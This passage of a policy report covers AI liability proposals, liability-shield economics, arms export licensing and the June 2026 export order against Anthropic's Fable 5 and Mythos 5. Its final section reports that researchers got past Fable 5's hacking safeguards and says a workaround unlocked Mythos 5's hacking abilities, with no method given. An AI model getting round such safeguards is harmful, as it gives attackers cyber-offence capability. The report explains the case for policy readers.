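In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A third party could be someone like Maya Gebala, who was shot by a ChatGPT user and had no dealings with OpenAI. The same month Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack other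 people's systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

The talks with the most powerful participants were about a federal duty of care. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks". Under the proposal, the government could also have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could have challenged that decision in federal court (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

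The Tumbler Ridge families may lose on the ground that OpenAI owed the victims no duty. A federal duty could solve that problem for victims of a catastrophe, though not for victims of an ordinary shooting, and only if Congress let them rely on it in court. If only the commerce secretary could enforce it, the duty would work more like a safety regulation.

The same proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, such as a model helping someone design a biological weapon. Depending on its wording, such a clause could also block injury suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law displacing state "requirements" for medical devices also barred many injury suits over devices that regulators had approved, because a tort duty is a kind of requirement. Congress could therefore create a shield for AI developers without ever debating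 one, if it displaced state "requirements" on catastrophic risk and did not expressly preserve tort claims.

In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed another draft, the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and create federal rules for frontier models. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the comparable state laws cap the total for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and override some state AI rules, but it would let states give greater protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) suggests that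 the draft's separate general savings clause, which preserves other law, may also leave plenty of room for general state laws, such as those on consumer protection, despite the stated goal of one federal rulebook.

### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The duty-of-care talks had stalled by late September, when Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Bills that Congress has not passed will expire in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

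Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and consumer protection, and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). That makes a broad federal shield less likely and a law like the CLAIM Act more likely. But President Trump can veto such a bill, and his administration asked Congress in its March policy framework to override state AI laws.

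A bill with sponsors in both parties may have better chances. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. It would rely on civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Civil penalties go to the government, so victims of a disaster would still depend on tort law for compensation.

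### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has already widened liability through its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

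The directive treats third-party crime in nearly the opposite way from PLCAA. Under PLCAA, a shooter's deliberate crime defeats a claim that the gun's design was defective, whereas the directive does not reduce a company's liability for a defect when another person's act helped cause the damage.

European victims will still face some of the difficulties that American ones do. Under the directive's preamble, information such as the content of an e-book is not a product, so a developer can argue that a chatbot's advice isn't one either. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover some open-weight models. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people bring negligence-type claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

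### Would Congress's reasons for PLCAA justify a shield for AI?

Congress feared that lawsuits would ruin the gun industry, and AI developers have some reason to fear the same. A company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to commit violence, and OpenAI faces 41 suits over one attack. But SB 3444 would not have stopped any of those suits, and it covered only companies that could afford to train enormous models. Remington's $73 million Sandy Hook settlement is less than the $100 million of computing that would make a model count as "frontier" under the bill. The bill would not have protected small developers, which a single lawsuit could destroy.

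A claim over a pandemic could bankrupt even a very large developer. That would hurt its other customers, and the victims might collect only part of what it owed them. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring insurance or capping liability at a high amount, as it did for sellers of security equipment in the SAFETY Act. Victims would recover more under either approach than under immunity.

Congress's second reason was to preserve access to guns, which the Second Amendment protects. No amendment mentions AI models, and the closest equivalent is the First Amendment right to speak and to receive information. But if chatbot output turns out to be protected speech, judges can limit lawsuits without Congress. They did so for newspapers in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which requires public officials suing for defamation to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly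 disregarded the truth. A court could develop a similar rule for chatbots and still let a family sue over a developer's decision to restore a dangerous user's account. A statutory shield would probably be much less selective about which lawsuits it blocked.

PLCAA's findings also include the gun industry's best moral argument, that an industry should not be blamed for harm "solely caused" by others. This argument has some force when a determined attacker asks a chatbot for facts he could easily have found elsewhere. It is weaker when the model wrote him a plan, because the developer's own system then contributed to the harm. Illinois's SB 3444 would have given developers the same immunity even when a model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The argument does not apply in that case, because there may be no criminal to blame.

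Congress's last reason was that legislatures, not judges and juries, should regulate the industry. AI developers can make a decent case that the same applies to them. After a tragedy, jurors would have to decide whether a developer's tests were good enough, a question on which experts disagree, and different juries could reach opposite answers about the same model. A legislature can hear from all sides and announce the rule in advance.

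When Congress passed PLCAA, federal law already required gun dealers to hold licences, keep sales records and run background checks. Congress has passed nothing comparable for frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes many AI bills and little progress towards enacting them. If lawmakers barred suits now because regulation is their job, they would remove one control on developers before putting another in place. Lawsuits also bring out facts that legislators need. The public will soon be able to read most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations because families sued.

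The legislature argument could become persuasive if Congress adopts serious testing rules and funds an agency to enforce them. The other reasons are weaker for AI than they were for guns, and some were contested for guns too.

### What a shield does to a safety budget

The economic objection to a shield is that a company will spend less on preventing harm if someone else pays for the damage. A hypothetical example shows how this happens and where ordinary liability also fails.

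Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs other people $5 billion. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the chance to 0.4%. This would reduce the average annual loss from $50 million (1% of $5 billion) to $20 million. The safeguard saves $30 million a year for $20 million, so society is better off if the developer buys it.

A developer that has to pay for the whole disaster will buy the safeguard, because the $30 million saving goes to the developer. If a shield protects the developer completely, the saving goes to potential victims, and liability gives the developer no reason to spend anything. It might still buy the safeguard to protect its reputation, keep its customers or obey a regulator.

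A third developer has no shield but is worth only $2 billion. If the disaster happens, it goes bankrupt and others bear the remaining $3 billion in losses. The safeguard would cut the developer's average loss from $20 million to $8 million, a saving of $12 million, but it costs $20 million, so the developer does not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The developer's limited assets already give it an informal shield, which would remain even if plaintiffs won every lawsuit against it.

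Fines can fail for the same reason. A state law that caps penalties at $3 million would not by itself persuade a developer to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard. The Great American AI Act draft allows fines of up to $1 million per day. At that maximum, three weeks without the safeguard would cost more than buying it for a year. But the fine would work only if a rule required the safeguard and somebody noticed that it was missing.

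Under ordinary negligence law, the first developer would probably still buy the safeguard. A court could compare its $20 million cost with the $30 million of harm it would prevent on average, and leaving it out would look careless. But the victims would have to know that the safeguard existed, what it cost and roughly how well it worked, and the developer would hold most of that information.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants strict liability partly because it does not trust the largest developers to take reasonable care. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to activities the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the houses it damages, however carefully it worked. The institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model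 bill for state legislatures, would apply that rule to catastrophes caused by frontier models. Victims would not have to identify the missing safeguard, which would help them greatly when only the developer knows which safeguards were possible. Strict liability would not help with the $2 billion company, however, because the company could not pay any more than before.

### The best case for a shield

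The example above leaves out the benefits of releasing the model, which are the strongest reason to protect developers. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported SB 3444 because the bill would reduce serious risks "while still allowing this technology to get into the hands of" people and businesses. Much of a model's value goes to people who pay little or nothing for it. If the developer is liable for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it may withhold a model that would do far more good than harm.

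Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same model is worth $300 million a year to everyone together, but the developer's own profit is $30 million before it pays for safety or lawsuits. Under full liability, the developer would spend $20 million on the safeguard and expect to pay another $20 million in damages. It would lose $10 million, so it would not release the model, and society would give up a net benefit of $260 million. If a liability shield required the safeguard, the developer would pay only the $20 million for prevention, keep $10 million and release the model.

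The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes a system along these lines in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that volunteer. In exchange, the developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The plan would also address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks, at least if certifiers required developers to test for those risks and saw the results.

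The argument is weaker for a company that already earns much of its product's value through subscriptions, since it has more to gain from release and can pass some of the cost of liability on to customers. It is stronger for a developer that gives its weights away, but a certifier would struggle to find a safeguard for open weights that users could not remove.

A liability shield's effect also depends on what a developer must do to qualify. SB 3444 would have let a developer leave the $20 million safeguard out of its own protocol and still receive full protection by following that protocol. Even a well-chosen condition can become outdated. If someone later invents a safeguard that costs $5 million and would prevent $10 million of harm a year, a developer that already has its certificate would not reduce its liability by adding it.

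### The best case against one

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the Illinois approach "pretty indefensible". He told Munis that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. His main concern is incentives. For many AI risks, nobody outside the company knows which precautions are worth taking, so a regulator cannot list them. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing it, even if the regulator doesn't know what that is.

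Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the fault standard. The law usually holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and she said intentional wrongdoing involving AI would be very hard to prove. Recklessness would be easier to prove, but a developer that had avoided testing for a risk could say it never knew the risk existed.

A shield also shifts the loss without reducing it. If the developer or its insurer doesn't bear the $5 billion in the example, it falls on the people who were injured, their families, and the hospitals and taxpayers who look after them. They are usually much less able than a large company to absorb the cost, and they had no control over the model.

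These objections are strongest against a full shield with easy conditions, and they do not show that unlimited liability is best. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested making AI companies carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. In the example, a law requiring $5 billion of cover would force even the $2 billion company to take the full cost of the disaster into account. If the insurer could verify the safeguard, it could charge the company about $30 million less for having it, and the company would buy the safeguard. But an insurer needs some basis for estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Without one, it may refuse to sell the policy, or charge so much that only the largest developers can afford it.

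Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's total liability for an accident but makes reactor operators contribute to a shared fund once a plant's own insurance runs out. According to PPC Land, the insurance pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Weil doubts that the model transfers easily to AI. Engineers know reasonably well which rules prevent a reactor accident, and regulators enforce them. He thinks that if the government covered the worst AI losses without equivalent regulation, it would give up on reducing the risk.

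## How does arms export licensing work?

Governments regulate arms exports before they happen. An American company that wants to sell weapons abroad usually needs permission from one of two federal departments, depending on the weapon.

The State Department licenses most exports of military equipment. The U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports* section, part of the Arms Export Control Act, authorises the president to decide what belongs on the US Munitions List and generally requires companies to get a licence to export anything on it. The list covers services and technical data as well as hardware, so teaching a foreign army to maintain a missile can require approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), the department authorised $226.8 billion in private sales in the 2025 fiscal year.

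Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It also licenses less sensitive military items and most civilian guns. Whether an item on its Commerce Control List needs a licence depends more on the destination, so a sale to Britain may need no licence when the same sale to China would. Most American exports need no licence. In the 2023 fiscal year, goods shipped under a BIS licence made up 0.4% of US exports by value, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

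### Finding the right entry

Exporters normally classify their own products. They start with the Munitions List, because State's rules take precedence over Commerce's, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List (CCL) Order of Review Decision Tool* explains. If the product is not there, they look for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code, such as 0A506 for semi-automatic rifles. A product that falls under Commerce's rules but matches no entry is "EAR99" and can go to most buyers without a licence.

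An exporter who is unsure which department is responsible for a product can ask the State Department to decide. An exporter who is unsure which Commerce Department code applies can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but in 2023 BIS took 201 days on average to answer, far longer than it took to process a licence application.

Classification is hardest for parts. Both lists cover whole weapons and components "specially designed" for them. A loose reading of that phrase would cover every screw in a fighter jet. The current Commerce definition took effect in October 2013 and works in two steps, which lawyers call "catch and release".

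The first step catches an item if its development gave it the properties peculiarly responsible for the performance described in the list entry. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use with a listed item. The second step releases ordinary things from that group, including screws, springs and washers of any shape. It also releases a part if it has the same function as, and an equivalent form to, a part already used in an uncontrolled product that is in production. A company can also have a part released if documents from the time of development show that it made the part for general use, or for both controlled and uncontrolled products.

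A handguard shaped to fit one military rifle is therefore specially designed, but the standard screws that hold it on are not. The law firm Steptoe considers the rule for parts clearer than the performance test, whose vague wording leaves much room for judgement.

Exporters apply the "specially designed" test only where a list entry uses those words, as the Bureau of Industry and Security stresses in its guidance. A general-purpose AI model would probably count as an ordinary product under the test, since nobody designed it for a weapon. But that would not help its developer if Commerce wrote an entry naming such models directly.

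### When an ordinary product needs a licence

Whether an export needs a licence depends on its destination as well as its classification. Each Commerce entry lists reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and a country chart shows where each reason applies. For example, under a new rule from the Commerce Department (2026), companies have generally been able since November 20 to send sound suppressors made only for shotguns to NATO members and nine other countries without a licence, but not elsewhere.

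The buyer's identity can also trigger a licence requirement. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people whom American exporters generally cannot supply without a licence, even with EAR99 goods. The list had more than 2,600 entries in 92 countries by late 2023. A listing is often close to a ban. From April to December 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, although it had granted more than 2,100 under President Biden.

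Under catch-all controls, an exporter needs a licence for almost any item, listed or not, if it knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for certain missiles. Similar rules cover exports to military users in some countries. Awareness of a high probability of such use counts as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. Catch-all controls resemble negligent entrustment, but they apply before anyone is hurt, and the government enforces them.

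An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a suppressor manufacturer in Ohio shows controlled production drawings to a visiting foreign engineer, US law treats this as a *deemed export* to the engineer's country. Officials can relax the rule where it would do more harm than good. When Commerce restricted advanced chip technology in October 2022, it let companies share some of it, without a licence, with Chinese nationals working in the United States, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

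Finally, BIS can notify a company by *is-informed letter* that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it published a broader rule. The June 2026 order to Anthropic probably relied on the same power. Letters are quick because BIS does not have to draft a regulation and invite comments. But the government does not publish them, so competitors may not know that a restriction exists and outsiders cannot judge whether it makes sense.

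### Two hundred rifles for Guatemala

Suppose an American manufacturer agrees to sell 200 semi-automatic hunting rifles to a gun dealer in Guatemala City. The Commerce Department controls exports of these rifles under entry 0A506 of its control list, while fully automatic rifles are on the State Department's list. Rifles under 0A506 need a licence for export to almost every country, so the manufacturer has to apply for one.

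Guatemala belongs to the Organization of American States, whose firearms convention requires an import certificate, so the dealer gets one from his government. The manufacturer then files an online application identifying the rifles, their intended use, the dealer and anyone else involved. BIS may also request an end-use certificate or ask officials to check the dealer.

BIS can refer the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approving it, refusing it or returning it without a decision. The State Department, for instance, might know that the dealer's brother supplies a criminal gang. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials and then, if necessary, to a more senior committee. In 2023 the first committee reviewed 614 cases and sent 45 to the senior one.

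Reviewers do not always see all the information relevant to an application. BIS writes reports on how risky foreign buyers are, but it keeps them on a separate classified site. Energy Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that they sometimes do not know a report exists. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that reviewers had recommended refusing applications just to start the dispute process, where they would get fuller information.

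The departments can approve the sale with conditions, such as a ban on reselling the rifles outside Guatemala. But BIS has sometimes removed conditions after the committee agreed to them. Defense officials said this happened with seven licences. BIS acknowledged five and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. It may have been right about each one, but the officials who wrote the conditions learned of the removals only when they looked up old cases.

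If BIS approves the sale, the licence normally lasts four years. The manufacturer files an electronic declaration listing the code and licence number before the rifles leave, and keeps its records for five years. BIS can revoke the licence if circumstances change, but this stops only rifles that have not yet shipped.

### How long it takes and how often officials refuse

The manufacturer will probably get its license. BIS handled 37,943 applications of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year, approving 85%, returning 13% without action and denying 2%. Of the 6,107 applications for firearms and related items, it approved 5,211, denied 72 (1.2%), returned 391 and revoked 433.

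Export review can be strict even when officials refuse few applications, because exporters avoid applying for sales they expect officials to refuse, and an approval may come with conditions that change the deal. But a low refusal rate means that the system's effect on guns comes mostly from deterrence and conditions, both of which are hard to measure.

The average time BIS took to process a license application rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, when it handled only about 30,500 applications. BIS points out that this is still within the 90 days the law allows and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. A letter released in July by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blames staff losses and cites reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. Both accounts could be true, because an average for completed applications leaves out those still waiting.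 CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters, also found waits far above the official average, though many of its respondents sell semiconductor products, which get unusual scrutiny.

A US State Department official said in September 2025 that the department's licences had taken 43 days on average over three years (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* reports that it closed 66% of standard applications in its newer licensing system within 20 working days in early 2026.

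Under both American statutes, deliberately exporting without a required licence can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine. The maximum civil penalty under the Arms Export Control Act is the greater of $1.2 million and twice the transaction's value, according to the version of the statute reproduced by CustomsMobile. Under Commerce's rules, it is the greater of $300,000 and twice the value. The government adjusts the fixed amounts for inflation. The value-based maximum matters most for large companies. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for supplying a company on the Entity List. BIS described this as the statutory maximum, which implies shipments worth about $126 million.

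### Civilian guns since 2020

Commerce has licensed exports of rifles like the ones in the example only since March 9, 2020, when the first Trump administration moved most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns off the Munitions List. Exporters still needed a licence for most destinations, but they now applied under a system that also exists to promote trade, instead of one built for weapons.

In April 2024 the Biden administration tightened Commerce's rules. It named 36 high-risk countries, including Guatemala, and told officials to refuse sales to private buyers there by default. It also shortened licences from four years to one and required more paperwork, such as purchase orders and, for some individual buyers, passports. Under these rules, officials would probably have refused the dealer in Guatemala City, but the country's police could still have applied for the same rifles.

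The second Trump administration withdrew nearly all of this on September 30, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Rule* (2025) said the change would create export opportunities worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The bureau later told Congress that the old rule had "prohibited" gun exports to 36 countries. That is wrong, because the presumption applied only to private buyers, and officials could override it.

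The evidence on both sides was thin. Commenters estimated that the presumption would cost the industry about $40 million of its $600 million in annual gun exports. In *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it had no specific figures for the harm. Critics had complained in 2024 that the bureau gave too little evidence of how often criminals obtained guns legally exported to private buyers.

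BIS did keep four new product codes from 2024, including 0A506. Before 2024, its data did not separate semi-automatic guns from other guns, which made it harder to look for signs of diversion. The codes cost exporters little and could help answer the critics' question. The 2025 rule also ended a requirement to notify Congress of certain semi-automatic gun sales.

Export controls have continued to loosen. In July 2026 the State Department (2026) announced that it was removing suppressors for non-automatic and semi-automatic guns from the Munitions List, and control over their export moved to the Commerce Department in November.

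### The Arms Trade Treaty and other common rules

Most countries that export weapons have their own licensing systems. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, sets a minimum standard for more than 110 states. It covers small arms as well as tanks, warships, missiles and other large weapons, but not dual-use goods in general.

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids some transfers outright. For example, a state may not break a UN arms embargo, or approve a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, Article 7 requires officials to assess whether the weapons would help or harm peace and security, and whether someone could use them for terrorism, organised crime or a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law. They then consider whether safeguards would reduce the risk. If an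 "overriding" risk remains, they must refuse the export.

The treaty does not define "overriding". A government could take it to mean that the risk must outweigh the sale's benefits for peace and security, which would let it approve a dangerous sale to an ally. Some states have said they read it as "substantial", which would rule out more sales.

The EU has eight common criteria for arms export licences. One requires member states to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law. Britain's criteria are similar. Each EU government issues its own licences, so two governments can disagree about the same customer. However, a government that wants to approve a sale another member state recently refused must consult that state first.

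Several of the largest military powers are outside the Arms Trade Treaty. Russia and India never signed it, and Israel signed but has not ratified it. China joined in 2020. The United States signed but has not ratified the treaty, and it told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to join. American policy therefore depends heavily on the president. President Biden's 2023 policy ruled out a transfer if the buyer would more likely than not use the weapons for atrocities. In April 2025 President Trump restored his 2018 policy, which rules out a transfer only if the government knows the weapons will be used for atrocities.

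The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control, and each member writes the lists into its own law. Members include the United States, Russia and India. Each member decides for itself whether to approve a particular sale. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia can block an addition that every other member wants. China and Israel are not members, though Israel follows the lists.

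### Victims and the courts

Export licensing provides no compensation for people harmed by exported weapons. If the Guatemalan dealer sells the rifles to a gang, the manufacturer has not broken export law unless it lied, ignored a licence condition or knew the dealer would do this. Even then, the fine would go to the US government, not to the people the gang shot.

An export licence also does not determine whether victims can sue. The manufacturer could rely on PLCAA in an American court with or without one. The *Boyle* defence for military contractors would not help the manufacturer, because the officials approved a buyer, not the rifle's design. If the manufacturer had knowingly exported without a licence, victims would have a stronger position because they could try to use PLCAA's predicate exception.

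The licence itself is also hard to challenge in the United States. Congress exempted Commerce's export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to sue federal agencies, and barred courts from reviewing what the president puts on the Munitions List. Exporters can still bring constitutional claims.

British courts are more open to challenges from outsiders. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group that had no part in the sales, challenged licences for weapons that Saudi Arabia could use in Yemen. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully because it had not tried to work out whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken humanitarian law. But ministers repeated the assessment, concluded that any violations were isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in 2020. The group lost a second challenge in 2023.

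In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 licences for exports to Israel because of the clear risk that Israel might use the equipment to violate humanitarian law in Gaza. It made an exception for parts that go into a shared international pool for the F-35 fighter jet, arguing that it could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole programme. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, and the High Court dismissed the case in June 2025. The judges considered the choice a matter for ministers, who answer to Parliament and voters. They also declined to rule on whether Britain had broken the Arms Trade Treaty, which Parliament has not made part of domestic law.

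## Can access to an AI model be licensed like an arms export?

The US government has applied export licensing to AI models twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful models on the Commerce Control List, but no one enforced that control. In June 2026 the Trump administration went further and required a licence before any foreigner could use two Anthropic models over the internet.

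### A control on copies

The 2025 control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would mainly have set up a tiered, worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also created a list entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, roughly the threshold Illinois later chose for its AI bills.

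Under the rule, an American developer would generally have needed a licence to send such weights to an Indian company's data centre. It would not have needed one to let the company's staff use the model through a website, because the weights would have stayed where they were. This was a fairly natural use of export law, since sending a file of weights abroad is much like sending a blueprint. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

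In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* considered several possible replacements, including a stricter worldwide licensing system and narrower controls aimed at chip smuggling.

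The formal repeal took another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in a rule that mainly restricts chips for overseas data centres. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The entry was still on the list, unused, when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June. It would have been little help to the department, because it covered only who received a copy of a model, and officials wanted to control who used the models.

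### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to find and fix security flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

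Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On Friday, June 12, after several phone calls with the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. He demanded that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of either model, including a deemed export (News Times, 2026). The restriction applied "until further notice" and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

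Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Lutnick's letter thus ended existing customers' use of the models within hours. Arms licensing is very different in this respect, because revoking a licence does not bring back rifles that have already shipped.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

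Lutnick eased the order on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, those organisations' foreign employees or its own. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials knew who would use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. This stage was the closest the government came to an ordinary export licence, which also names its recipients.

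On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic does not "adhere to its commitments". That condition gives him continuing influence over Anthropic's future models.

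### How strong was the government's case?

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said publicly that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

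Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call, only asking Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities. Anthropic reran the reported tests on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover.

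These tests are good evidence that the reported results were not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have achieved by developing the technique further, which is what an intelligence service would try to do. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. It says government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government has published no evidence for the claim that the workaround opened up the model's full abilities, so outsiders cannot check it.

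Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He told members that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When they asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, assesses models.

Some observers suspected that the export order was retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February for refusing to allow certain military uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. A federal judge had already found the blacklisting to be an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Retaliation may have affected how harshly officials treated Anthropic, but it is less convincing as the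 whole explanation because two weeks after the order the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, to hold back a new model.

The fix was also fairly modest. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly explained lifting the controls by saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. "Alignment" could refer to the filter, the company's promises or both.

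### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second, section 744.22(b) of Commerce's regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries.

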